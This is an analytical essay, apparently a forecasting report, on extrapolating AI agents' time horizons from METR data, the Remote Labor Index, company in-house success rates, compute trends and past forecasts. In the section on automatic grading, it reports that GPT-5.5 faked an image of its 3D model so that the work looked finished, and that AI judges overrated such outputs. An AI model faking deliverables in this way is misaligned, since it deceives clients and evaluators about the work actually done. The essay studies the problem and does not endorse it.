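Kwa and colleagues define the human times behind these thresholds as the times taken by skilled people with no context for the specific task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls these people "human contractors".

In METR's small in-house trial, the people who maintain its code were five to 18 times as fast as contractors, so a change that takes a maintainer one hour could count as anything from a five-hour task to an 18-hour one on METR's scale. This range is rough, but it matters when comparing a horizon with task lengths from another source. For example, Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long code changes at OpenAI would take an engineer, and told them not to count time spent learning the codebase, so the estimates are in maintainer's hours.

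Witkin argues that METR's times are too long even for contractors, because METR paid people by the hour and they earned more by working slowly. But METR also paid bonuses, including one for speed. On a task that takes people eight hours on average, at $75 an hour, success would earn a $300 bonus (half the hourly rate times the average time), and the fastest person would earn another $600. Working an extra hour would bring in $75 but put the $600 at risk. People with no hope of being fastest still had a reason to work slowly, so some bias is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is large.

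The next table converts each test into a 50% horizon on METR's scale. It assumes that 50% horizons are five times as long as 80% horizons, and that maintainers' hours should be multiplied by five to 18, which is METR's range.

| Test | Equivalent 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% horizon of an eight-hour day | 40 hours |
| 50% horizon of a work-month | 167 hours |
| 80% horizon of a 40-hour week | 200 hours |
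| 50% horizon of a work-month, in maintainers' hours | 835 to 3,000 hours |
| 80% horizon of a 40-hour week, in maintainers' hours | 1,000 to 3,600 hours |

The highest threshold is 90 times the lowest, a difference of 6.5 doublings. The rows in contractors' hours are the natural ones to use for a contractor, and their thresholds differ by only a factor of five. The rows in maintainers' hours apply if the client expects the agent to replace someone who already knows the code.

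### The Remote Labor Index

Measuring client acceptance requires a different kind of test, based on finished work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark (RLI) of 240 freelance projects. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers their past work along with the brief and input files. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three trained evaluators compare it with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the freelancer. The evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time.

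Software is a minority of RLI. Only a few of its 23 kinds of work, such as web development and game development, are mainly programming. The rest include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture. RLI excludes desktop and mobile development and software testing, and the RLI paper gives back-end development as an example of work that evaluators can't easily judge on a web-based platform. RLI therefore covers freelancers in general better than software contractors.

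The series spans just over a year. Scores up to July 2026 come from Mazeika and colleagues and from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Later scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the date of the July update and reports a slightly higher score for Fable 5, 16.1%.

| Agent | Published by | Automation rate | Logit |
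|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | −3.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | July 2026 | 4.2% | −3.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | −2.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | −2.40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | −1.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | −1.52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | −1.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | −1.31 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | −0.35 |

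The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, a factor of 16.5, or four doublings of about three months each. Reaching 100% takes another 1.3 doublings, so an exponential through those two scores gets there around March 2027. Three months later it reaches 200%, which is impossible for a share, so an exponential can describe a share only while it is small.

### Extrapolating a score that can't exceed 100%

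The usual remedy is to fit a straight line to the logit of the score:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A score of 50% has a logit of zero, and the logit grows without limit as the score approaches 100%. A straight line on the logit scale becomes an S-curve on the percentage scale, with a ceiling at 100%.

On RLI the logit rose by 3.31 in a little over 12 months, or 0.27 a month. Continuing at that rate gives these dates:

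- 50% in December 2026
- 80% in late May 2027
- 90% in late August 2027
- 95% in November 2027

In March 2027, when the exponential reaches 100%, the logit line is at about 67%.

This line passes through only two points, both uncertain. The 2.5% is six projects out of 240, which gives a 95% range of about 1.1% to 5.3%. That uncertainty alone could put the 80% date anywhere from April to July 2027. The other point rests on a single model, Fable 5.2, which scored almost twice as high as any other model in the table. If the line ends instead at GPT-6 Astra, released in September, it reaches 80% around September 2027. The date also depends on the assumed ceiling. If evaluators would never accept more than 90% of an agent's work, because of unclear briefs or differences in taste, the 80% date moves to July.

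The testing conditions also changed. In 2025, agents had a default limit of one hour per session, and an attempt cost $2.34 on average. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised each draft and sent it back for revision. This is closer to how a client would use an agent, so the later scores may be more realistic, but some of the measured growth comes from bigger budgets and better tools.

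Even a score near 100% wouldn't show that AI can do all contractor work, because RLI leaves some of it untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that tasks in benchmarks like RLI are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean AI could automate whole professions. This objection is weaker for contractors than for employees, because a well-briefed freelance job is supposed to be self-contained. But RLI excludes all projects that require talking to the client, and many real briefs need at least one round of questions.

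### Jobs where length doesn't predict success

On METR's curve, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has about a 75% chance of completing a task of RLI's median length. GPT-6 Astra, which has roughly that horizon, scored 20.8% on RLI. Much of the difference is probably due to RLI being full of visual work. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceive images poorly.

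On RLI, an agent's success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer, and if anything it rises slightly. The Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons can't be applied to RLI. If success is the same at every length, the fitted 50% horizon is zero when the overall success rate is below 50% and infinite when it is above. The overall rate on RLI could pass 50% within months, which would move the fitted horizon from zero to infinity without a corresponding jump in ability.

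The Center for AI Safety thinks the link between task length and difficulty holds in coding. METR's data support that, but SWE-Lancer, a benchmark OpenAI built from real freelance software jobs with known prices, is a counterexample. According to METR, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a decent stand-in for hours, since the correlation between them is 0.785 on logarithmic scales in RLI, where both are known. The METR researcher who raised the problem wrote that he still didn't know the reason.

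Clients may pay for work that takes a person time but is easy for a model, such as reading a large codebase. METR may also have chosen long tasks that are hard for models in a way that ordinary long jobs are not. In either case, a longer horizon on METR's tasks wouldn't reliably mean that models could do bigger freelance jobs. A forecaster who assumes it does is relying on a relationship that OpenAI looked for in real software jobs and didn't find.

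### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

A software client usually cares whether the code works and whether other people can work with it afterwards. SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, uses automatic tests to check only whether the code works. METR then looked at whether maintainers would merge the results. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, according to the blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*.

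If maintainers reject half of the passing code whatever the length of the task, moving to slightly shorter tasks can't make up for the loss. They would merge 25% of an agent's work at its 50% horizon and 40% at its 80% horizon. The merge rate could never exceed half, even for trivial changes, and the agent would have no 50% "merge horizon". In practice reviewers probably reject a smaller share of short changes than long ones, but a forecaster would need rejection rates for both to turn a merge rate into hours.

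Witkin makes a broader version of this complaint. METR scored its original tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that separate them from real work. Few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, for example, and hardly any involve an environment that changes while the agent is working. On the messier half of the tasks, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But the 30% is an average over tasks of many lengths, so it can't be compared directly with a 50% horizon, and it describes models that are now well over a year old. Witkin also found that 21 of the 35 task families he could identify had public tasks or public solutions. This is mostly no longer a concern, because Barry's later check on TH1.1 changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%.

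METR has since tried tasks that no program can score. In its November 2026 update, it asked models to design AI evaluations, and its researchers graded the designs. They considered none useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But designing a good evaluation is closer to a senior researcher's job than to a contractor's, so failing at it is only weak evidence that a model couldn't follow a contractor's brief.

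The same caution applies to Hong's test on Epoch AI's own work, in which none of six models met the standard for employees. An organisation expects its employees to know its methods and house style, but it might accept a weaker draft from a freelancer and finish the job itself.

### What OpenAI and Google see on their own tasks

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at the work their staff give them. For a September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions, estimate how long each task would take a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. The report excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. In the six months of sessions it analyzed, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

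According to the November report, agents' success rate at finishing tasks on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates differ widely between kinds of work, and the lower rates are the relevant ones for a software contractor. OpenAI reports 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure.

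These rates are worse than METR's chart would suggest. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates the 80% horizon on in-house work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. He then estimates the horizons that METR's chart would imply for the same companies' models, using the rule of thumb that converts the Epoch Capabilities Index into 80% horizons. Those horizons are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

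Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for requests that were ambiguous or impossible and for faults in the agents' tools. OpenAI's two success rates for October allow a rough check. METR's logistic curve, drawn through the two rates with each placed at the middle of its range on a log scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The agreement with Naam is partly luck, because the rates don't include his adjustment and rounding alone could put the 80% horizon anywhere from 13 to 21 minutes. Still, his figure is the right order of magnitude. Google's nine minutes comes from a chart for a single period, so it can't show a trend.

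The main reply to Naam is that the two sets of hours measure different things. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code might need 20 minutes for something that takes a contractor several hours. Naam allows for a factor of up to ten, which is too small to explain his gap, but the factor reached 18 in METR's own trial. Dividing his ratios by five to 18 leaves a gap of roughly two to eight times. At 50% reliability, even less of the gap may remain, because GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours on METR's tasks is about 18 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data.

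This reply works only if OpenAI's task lengths are the hours an insider would need, and OpenAI describes them only as estimated human work. The estimates are also imprecise. When Epoch AI had three leading models estimate how long the same code changes would take, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest on the median change.

Researchers also write vaguer requests than benchmark designers. A client has to give a freelancer most of the context that colleagues who share an office and a codebase can leave out. A well-briefed contractor job therefore probably falls between METR's tasks and OpenAI's in-house requests, so it is better to treat Naam's ratios as an upper limit on the gap for contractors. Applying the factor of 41 to the one-week test would raise its threshold from 200 hours to 8,200, about 200 times the lowest threshold in the earlier table.

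People have preferred agents to human help despite the agents' low success rates. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that standard while failing most such tasks if someone steers it and can easily check its work, but a client who hires a contractor usually wants to avoid that supervision.

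### Is the gap constant or growing?

As with errors in the human times, a constant gap between METR's tasks and real jobs only raises the threshold, while a growing gap also lengthens the doubling time.

Expressing the series in logits makes them comparable. On METR's curve, success on tasks of a fixed length rises by β × 0.693 logits, or about 0.6, each time the horizon doubles. The table compares the actual gains with those that METR's 3.6-month doubling time would imply over the same months.

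| Series | Period | Actual gain in logits | Gain implied by METR's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLI, best score | October 2025 to November 2026 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI, two to four hours | March to October 2026 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI, four to eight hours | March to October 2026 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

OpenAI's in-house success has kept pace with METR's chart, and scores on RLI have risen faster, helped by larger budgets. Neither series is evidence that progress on METR's tasks is failing to carry over to other work. However, OpenAI warns that part of its improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae.

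Naam nevertheless finds the gap growing quickly, because he looks at 80% reliability. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend. This can happen when agents get much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, as they did between March and October. The same two-point calculation gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes for March, so by October the 50% horizon had grown by a factor of 2.6 and the 80% horizon by a factor of only 1.3.

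Automatic grading can also increasingly overstate performance as models improve. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for RLI and tuned it to match human evaluators on earlier models, which had an automation rate of about 3%. The judge greatly overestimated newer models' rates. It put GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D model itself. The problem is probably smaller for METR's tasks, which have more objective scoring than RLI, but better models may well be better at producing work that only looks finished.

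A constant gap is the more reasonable assumption for a forecast at 50% reliability. At 80%, it is unclear whether that assumption is reasonable. If OpenAI's 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would go from 16 minutes to a full working day in about a year and a half. At the pace of the two-point calculation, it would take more than seven years, though the rounding in OpenAI's percentages alone makes that pace very uncertain.

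## What can knowledge of causes add to a short series?

Anyone who extends a trend line assumes that the causes of the growth will keep growing as they did. A year of data can't test this. The points on the chart would look the same whether AI companies made a year of fast progress by using up a reserve they can't refill or by finding a lasting source of growth. Data on the inputs to AI development can help distinguish the two cases.

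Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes one such reserve. Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to making AI chips. Developers also had huge amounts of digital text to train on. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown 1,000-fold, or about fivefold a year. The author expects some of these advantages to run out.

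### From compute to time horizons

Algorithmic progress lets developers get the same result with less training compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Their model comes down to

doublings of the horizon = 0.454 × (doublings of training compute + doublings of algorithmic efficiency)

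They estimated the 0.454 from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, although the trend levelled off slightly at the top. The evidence is limited, because it covers only two families and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. Working backwards from METR's trend, they estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 37.

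The model also assumes that compute limits algorithmic progress, since researchers need it to run experiments. In the long run, each doubling of experimental compute then leads to a fixed number of doublings in efficiency, and an estimate for OpenAI is 0.95. Each doubling of compute eventually adds 0.454 × 1.95 = 0.89 doublings to the horizon, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

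This relationship fits METR's long-run trend but not the recent one. Compute growth of four times a year gives a doubling time of just under seven months. Compute growth alone doesn't explain the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, which would require compute to grow about 13-fold a year. All available measures are far lower. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four to five times a year. Kwa (2026) wrote in July that compute was tripling every year. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the peak performance of all AI chips sold to date grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

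### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of a slowdown in compute growth using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. In these projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay grows with the threshold because more of the growth has to happen in the slow years. The delays are longer if extra compute also brings diminishing returns, for which the data give weak evidence.

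These dates are already outdated, because GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of roughly one week in September 2026. A work-month is only 2.1 doublings beyond that, so even at seven months per doubling, the horizon gets there around the end of 2027, before the projected slowdown. A forecaster who measures the work-month in maintainers' hours might need a threshold of 3,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings away. The horizon would reach that threshold in the summer of 2028 at the fast rate and the spring of 2030 at the slow one, so a compute slowdown could delay it considerably.

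By leaving out research labour, the model rules out a "software-only singularity", where AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, they found that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they didn't model AI systems doing a growing share of the research, which could make up for much more of the lost compute.

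### Was the fast trend a one-off gain from reinforcement learning?

One explanation for the fast growth since 2024 is that developers moved compute into reinforcement learning. They had used little compute for it before, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total budgets.

Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 3% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while total compute triples. Its share rises to 10% after one year and 33% after two, and would reach 100% before the end of the third. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as total compute. Models keep the ability they have gained, but the horizon goes back to growing at its earlier rate. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would leave horizons about ten times as long as they would have been. A line fitted to those two years would be much too steep for later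 years.

There is little public evidence on how far the shift to reinforcement learning has gone. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports figures from a product head at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several developers. He or she said in February 2026 that over half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These figures describe one supplier's work, not how developers divide their compute. If reinforcement learning's share of developers' spending followed the same path, it could at most double once more.

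Some forecasters who made this argument early in 2026 expected growth to slow that year and return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026 or in 2027. So far, the slowdown hasn't appeared. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the horizon rose from 5.3 hours to about 40, doubling about every three and a half months. With seven-month doublings, it would have reached only about 14 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, also shows no return to the old pace.

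The prediction may have failed because developers found another source of growth. OpenAI has published how well its models predict text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from later training and the move to reasoning models, as the one-off argument claims. But pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the gain was large. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of this curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

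The argument may still hold in the longer run, since no part of a budget can outgrow the whole indefinitely. Reinforcement learning also needs practice tasks. Dwarkesh, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, notes that a thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a code repository, but would be blocked if they all practised buying things on Amazon. Developers have to build imitation websites and applications instead, which takes a lot of labour. Progress could therefore continue for longer on a contractor's coding than on the parts of the job that involve other people or outside services.

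### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Progress might not slow down, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons are now that long, but estimates of how much AI helps differ widely.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before 2025, although the company says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. Kwa converted the figure into a gain in research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with the other half, a standard economic model gives a gain of √8, or 2.8 times. He lowered this to about 2.5 because AI may write longer code than necessary and speeds up unimportant code the most. *My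 picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, gives a lower estimate of 1.6 times for engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, up 62% in a month. When researchers were asked how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40%. Taken literally, that means six people with agents are worth ten without them. A randomised trial would be better evidence, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that its trials have become unreliable because some developers refuse to take part or hold back tasks they expect AI to speed up. Many also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to measure.

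More productive researchers don't speed up research in proportion, because experiments still need compute. Kwa uses a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

A labour speed-up of 2.5 makes research 1.66 times as fast. Tripling compute makes it 1.64 times as fast, which is almost the same. By this formula, all the help that AI gave researchers by mid-2026 sped up research about as much as one year of compute growth. Doubling the pace of research through labour alone would require a labour speed-up of 3.5.

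METR's later study of Anthropic gives a rough check on Kwa's estimate. If the company's progress has doubled in speed but would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, then AI contributed a factor of 1.67. The formula converts this into a labour speed-up of 2.5, the same as Kwa's estimate, though both numbers are too uncertain for the match to mean much.

### When would doubling times keep shrinking?

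Even a large speed-up from AI doesn't by itself make growth superexponential. Economists often model research with an equation in which ideas get harder to find:

growth rate of software efficiency = R / S^β

Here S is the efficiency reached so far, R is the amount of research being done and β sets how quickly further gains get harder. If AI doubled R once and then stopped improving, the growth rate of S would double at first, then drift back towards its old value as S increased. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of such an adjustment takes only months.

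Doubling times keep shrinking only if R grows faster than S^β. Suppose compute and human staff stay fixed, and each 1% gain in efficiency raises research output by ε%. The feedback then shortens doubling times only if ε is larger than β. With β at 0.5, for example, doubling AI efficiency would have to raise research output by more than 41%.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes it possible to work out ε. Kwa wrote it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, with eight parameters instead of 33 and no time-horizon data. Research output is

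R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do only the remaining tasks, so automating 90% of the work lets the same labour cover ten times as much. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. The fraction f rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, and the parameter v sets how fast.

With compute and staff fixed, ε in this model equals α × f × v. Kwa puts α at no more than 0.35 and v at no more than 0.67, and f can't exceed one. The feedback is therefore at most about 0.23, which is below his lowest value for β, 0.3. AI assistance speeds up research a great deal in this model, but it can't make doubling times shrink unless inputs from outside also grow.

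This follows partly from deliberately cautious assumptions. In Kwa's model, AI systems never automate all of the research, and they don't become better than people at choosing which experiments to run. A model that allowed either could have much stronger feedback.

Progress is still fast in Kwa's simulations, because compute and staff also grow. He assumed that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and staff doubles every year until 2029, and that software efficiency initially improves fivefold a year. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is in the second half of 2032. Slower automation or a higher β delays it the most, while the division between labour and compute matters little. Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses and says that testing the model on earlier years probably isn't feasible, because AI did little AI research before 2025. Automating 99% of AI research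 is also much harder than completing a well-briefed software job, so 2032 isn't a forecast for contractor-level agents.

Several bottlenecks could keep the feedback weak. Agents can write experiments faster than a company can find the compute to run them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also mentions the friction of fitting AI into existing work. Judgement may also be a limit, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America adds that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. In its study of Anthropic, METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion. Companies could also choose to slow down. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,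 has called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Which inputs are easier to forecast than the horizon?

The table compares how precisely researchers can measure the growth of two inputs and of the time horizon itself.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of AI chips to run agents | 4.6 times | 4.2 to 5.1 (90%) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 (95%) |
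| Time horizon, five models from 2025 | 8.5 times | 2.7 to 27 (95%) |

Compute is the only driver that is clearly easier to forecast than the horizon. Most chips stay in use for years, so a slowdown appears in sales before it appears in total capacity. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for running agents as those sold a year earlier. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will fall from 4.6 times a year towards 3.3. Epoch AI also expects a smaller gain from Nvidia's next generation of chips, about 2.2 times per chip, compared with eight times between the H200 and the GB300. These are estimates of what the hardware can do, and a test with one model reached only about half the calculated speed. They also don't show how much capacity companies will use for training instead of serving customers.

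Forecasters can predict that the boost from reinforcement learning must eventually end, but they need developers' spending figures to predict when. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than the horizon, partly because Whitfill and colleagues estimated it from the horizon. The effect of AI assistance is no easier to measure, since estimates from the first half of 2026 ranged from 1.6 to 2.5 times. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track their research headcount and how they divide their compute, and suggest that outsiders estimate both from public sources.

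To predict the date from compute, forecasters need to know both how fast compute will grow and how much a given increase lengthens the horizon. If compute triples every year, the relationship from Whitfill and colleagues gives a doubling time of about eight and a half months, more than twice METR's latest estimate.

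## How have earlier extrapolations turned out?

Forecasts that extended METR's recent trend have come close to what METR later measured. Those that extended the longer trend, which starts in 2019, were too low by a factor of about four by early 2026 and six by September. Neither trend's predicted date for agents completing tasks that take a person a month can be checked yet, because both dates fall in 2027 or later.

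### Two growth rates from March 2025

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues gave two growth rates. Their long-run trend doubles every 207 days, and the line they fitted to seven models doubles faster, about every 3.5 months according to Lifland and Jurkovic. The table extends both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. It also shows the predictions of a line fitted to the five 2025 models, the last of which came out in November 2025.

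| Model | Release | 207 days | 3.5 months | Five-model line | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 2.6 hours | 6.5 hours | 6.4 hours | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 9.4 hours | 8.9 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.8 hours | 14 hours | 13 hours | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6.6 hours | 40 hours | 33 hours | About 40 hours |

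The last row is the least comparable because METR had changed its tasks by then. Still, the horizon doubled roughly every three and a half months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra, which is far below the interval of 166 to 240 days around the long-run rate. The trend changed, which that interval didn't allow for. The seven-model line, in which Kwa and colleagues had little confidence, has been much more accurate than the long-run line.

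Malo and colleagues ran a similar check in October 2026. They fitted a line only to leading models released before February 2025, when the first coding agents arrived, and compared it with the eight leading models that METR measured afterwards. All eight were above the line, and the median model had 3.6 times the predicted horizon. The eight results amount to one error in the growth rate, because a line that is too flat will be too low for every later model. That makes them less surprising than they would be if each model had an independent 50% chance of landing above the line, in which case all eight would do so about once in 256 tries.

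The same paper also contains a forecast of when models would reach a 40-hour work week, based on METR's data on the old tasks, which ended with models from April 2026. Extending the trend since 2023 gave a date around December 2026, and extending the trend since 2019 gave November 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached that level in September 2026, about three months before the earlier date and 14 months before the later one.

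### Why a few hits say little about 2027

The five-model line was 26% too low for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 20% too low for Claude Mythos Preview. The error for Opus 4.6 may be larger. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR initially reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered it to 12 when it corrected its fitting procedure in March. The five 2025 values predate the correction, so 14.5 hours is the fairer comparison, and it is 1.6 times the prediction.

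These targets were easy to hit because, with only five points, the 95% prediction interval for a single model is wide. It runs from 3 to 25 hours for Opus 4.6 and from 4 to 42 hours for Mythos Preview. The measurements are also imprecise. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and got a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

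Very different curves would have passed the same test. For Mythos Preview, the line gives 13 hours, the S-curve with a 40-hour ceiling that was compared with it earlier gives 11, and the hyperbola gives 18. All three values are within METR's interval, so if the Mythos result supports the line, it also supports the other two curves, although the three are far apart by June 2027.

The accurate forecasts count against a return to the old pace. A seven-month doubling time from the middle of 2025 would give Mythos Preview a time horizon of just under six hours, below METR's interval. But any doubling time from about two to five months fits that interval, and at those rates the time horizon would reach one work-month between July 2026 and early 2028. The measurement of GPT-6 Astra makes the earliest of these dates very unlikely, but it doesn't narrow the late end much because its uncertainty is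 probably large too.

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) also made a successful forecast for Mythos Preview. On 7 April, a month before METR published its estimate, it predicted a time horizon of 16 hours. Donahue already had the model's scores on other benchmarks and converted them into a time horizon, using the relationship between the two in 14 earlier reasoning models. His success supports the conversion but isn't evidence about growth, since he didn't have to predict how good the model would be.

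### Cotra's range for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. That range implies doubling times of roughly four and a half to eight and a half months, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025. Extending the five-model line to the end of the year gives 62 hours, so Cotra gave most of the weight to the long-run trend.

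Anthropic released Opus 4.6 three weeks later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra noted that METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

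The outcome so far is between Cotra's two forecasts. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon in September was already at the top of her January range. One more doubling at METR's latest rate would bring the horizon to about 80 hours around the new year, too high for the January range and too low for her March guess. A better model may already have passed 100 hours without METR having published a figure for it. If not, Cotra's forecasts will have moved from below the trend to above it, largely because of one very uncertain measurement.

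### SWE-bench Verified and a resolved survey

Forecasts of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, erred in the opposite direction. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems by January 2026. They first used a straight line to estimate from a model's release date its Elo rating, a score based on which of two chatbot answers people prefer. They then used an S-curve to estimate the benchmark score from the Elo rating.

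They chose this method from six they tested on the past scores of 38 models. Its typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates. They published no interval around the 87%, but they used a bootstrap to get a range of dates for reaching 90%.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, six points below the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues had forecast. That miss is smaller than the method's typical error, but it is large this close to the top of the scale, because agents failed on 19% of the problems instead of 13%, almost half as many again. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low, because it ignored the gains from longer reasoning by the models.

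The forecast was early by no more than about three months. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February, according to a comment under the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, and Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, so the best agents had passed 87% by then.

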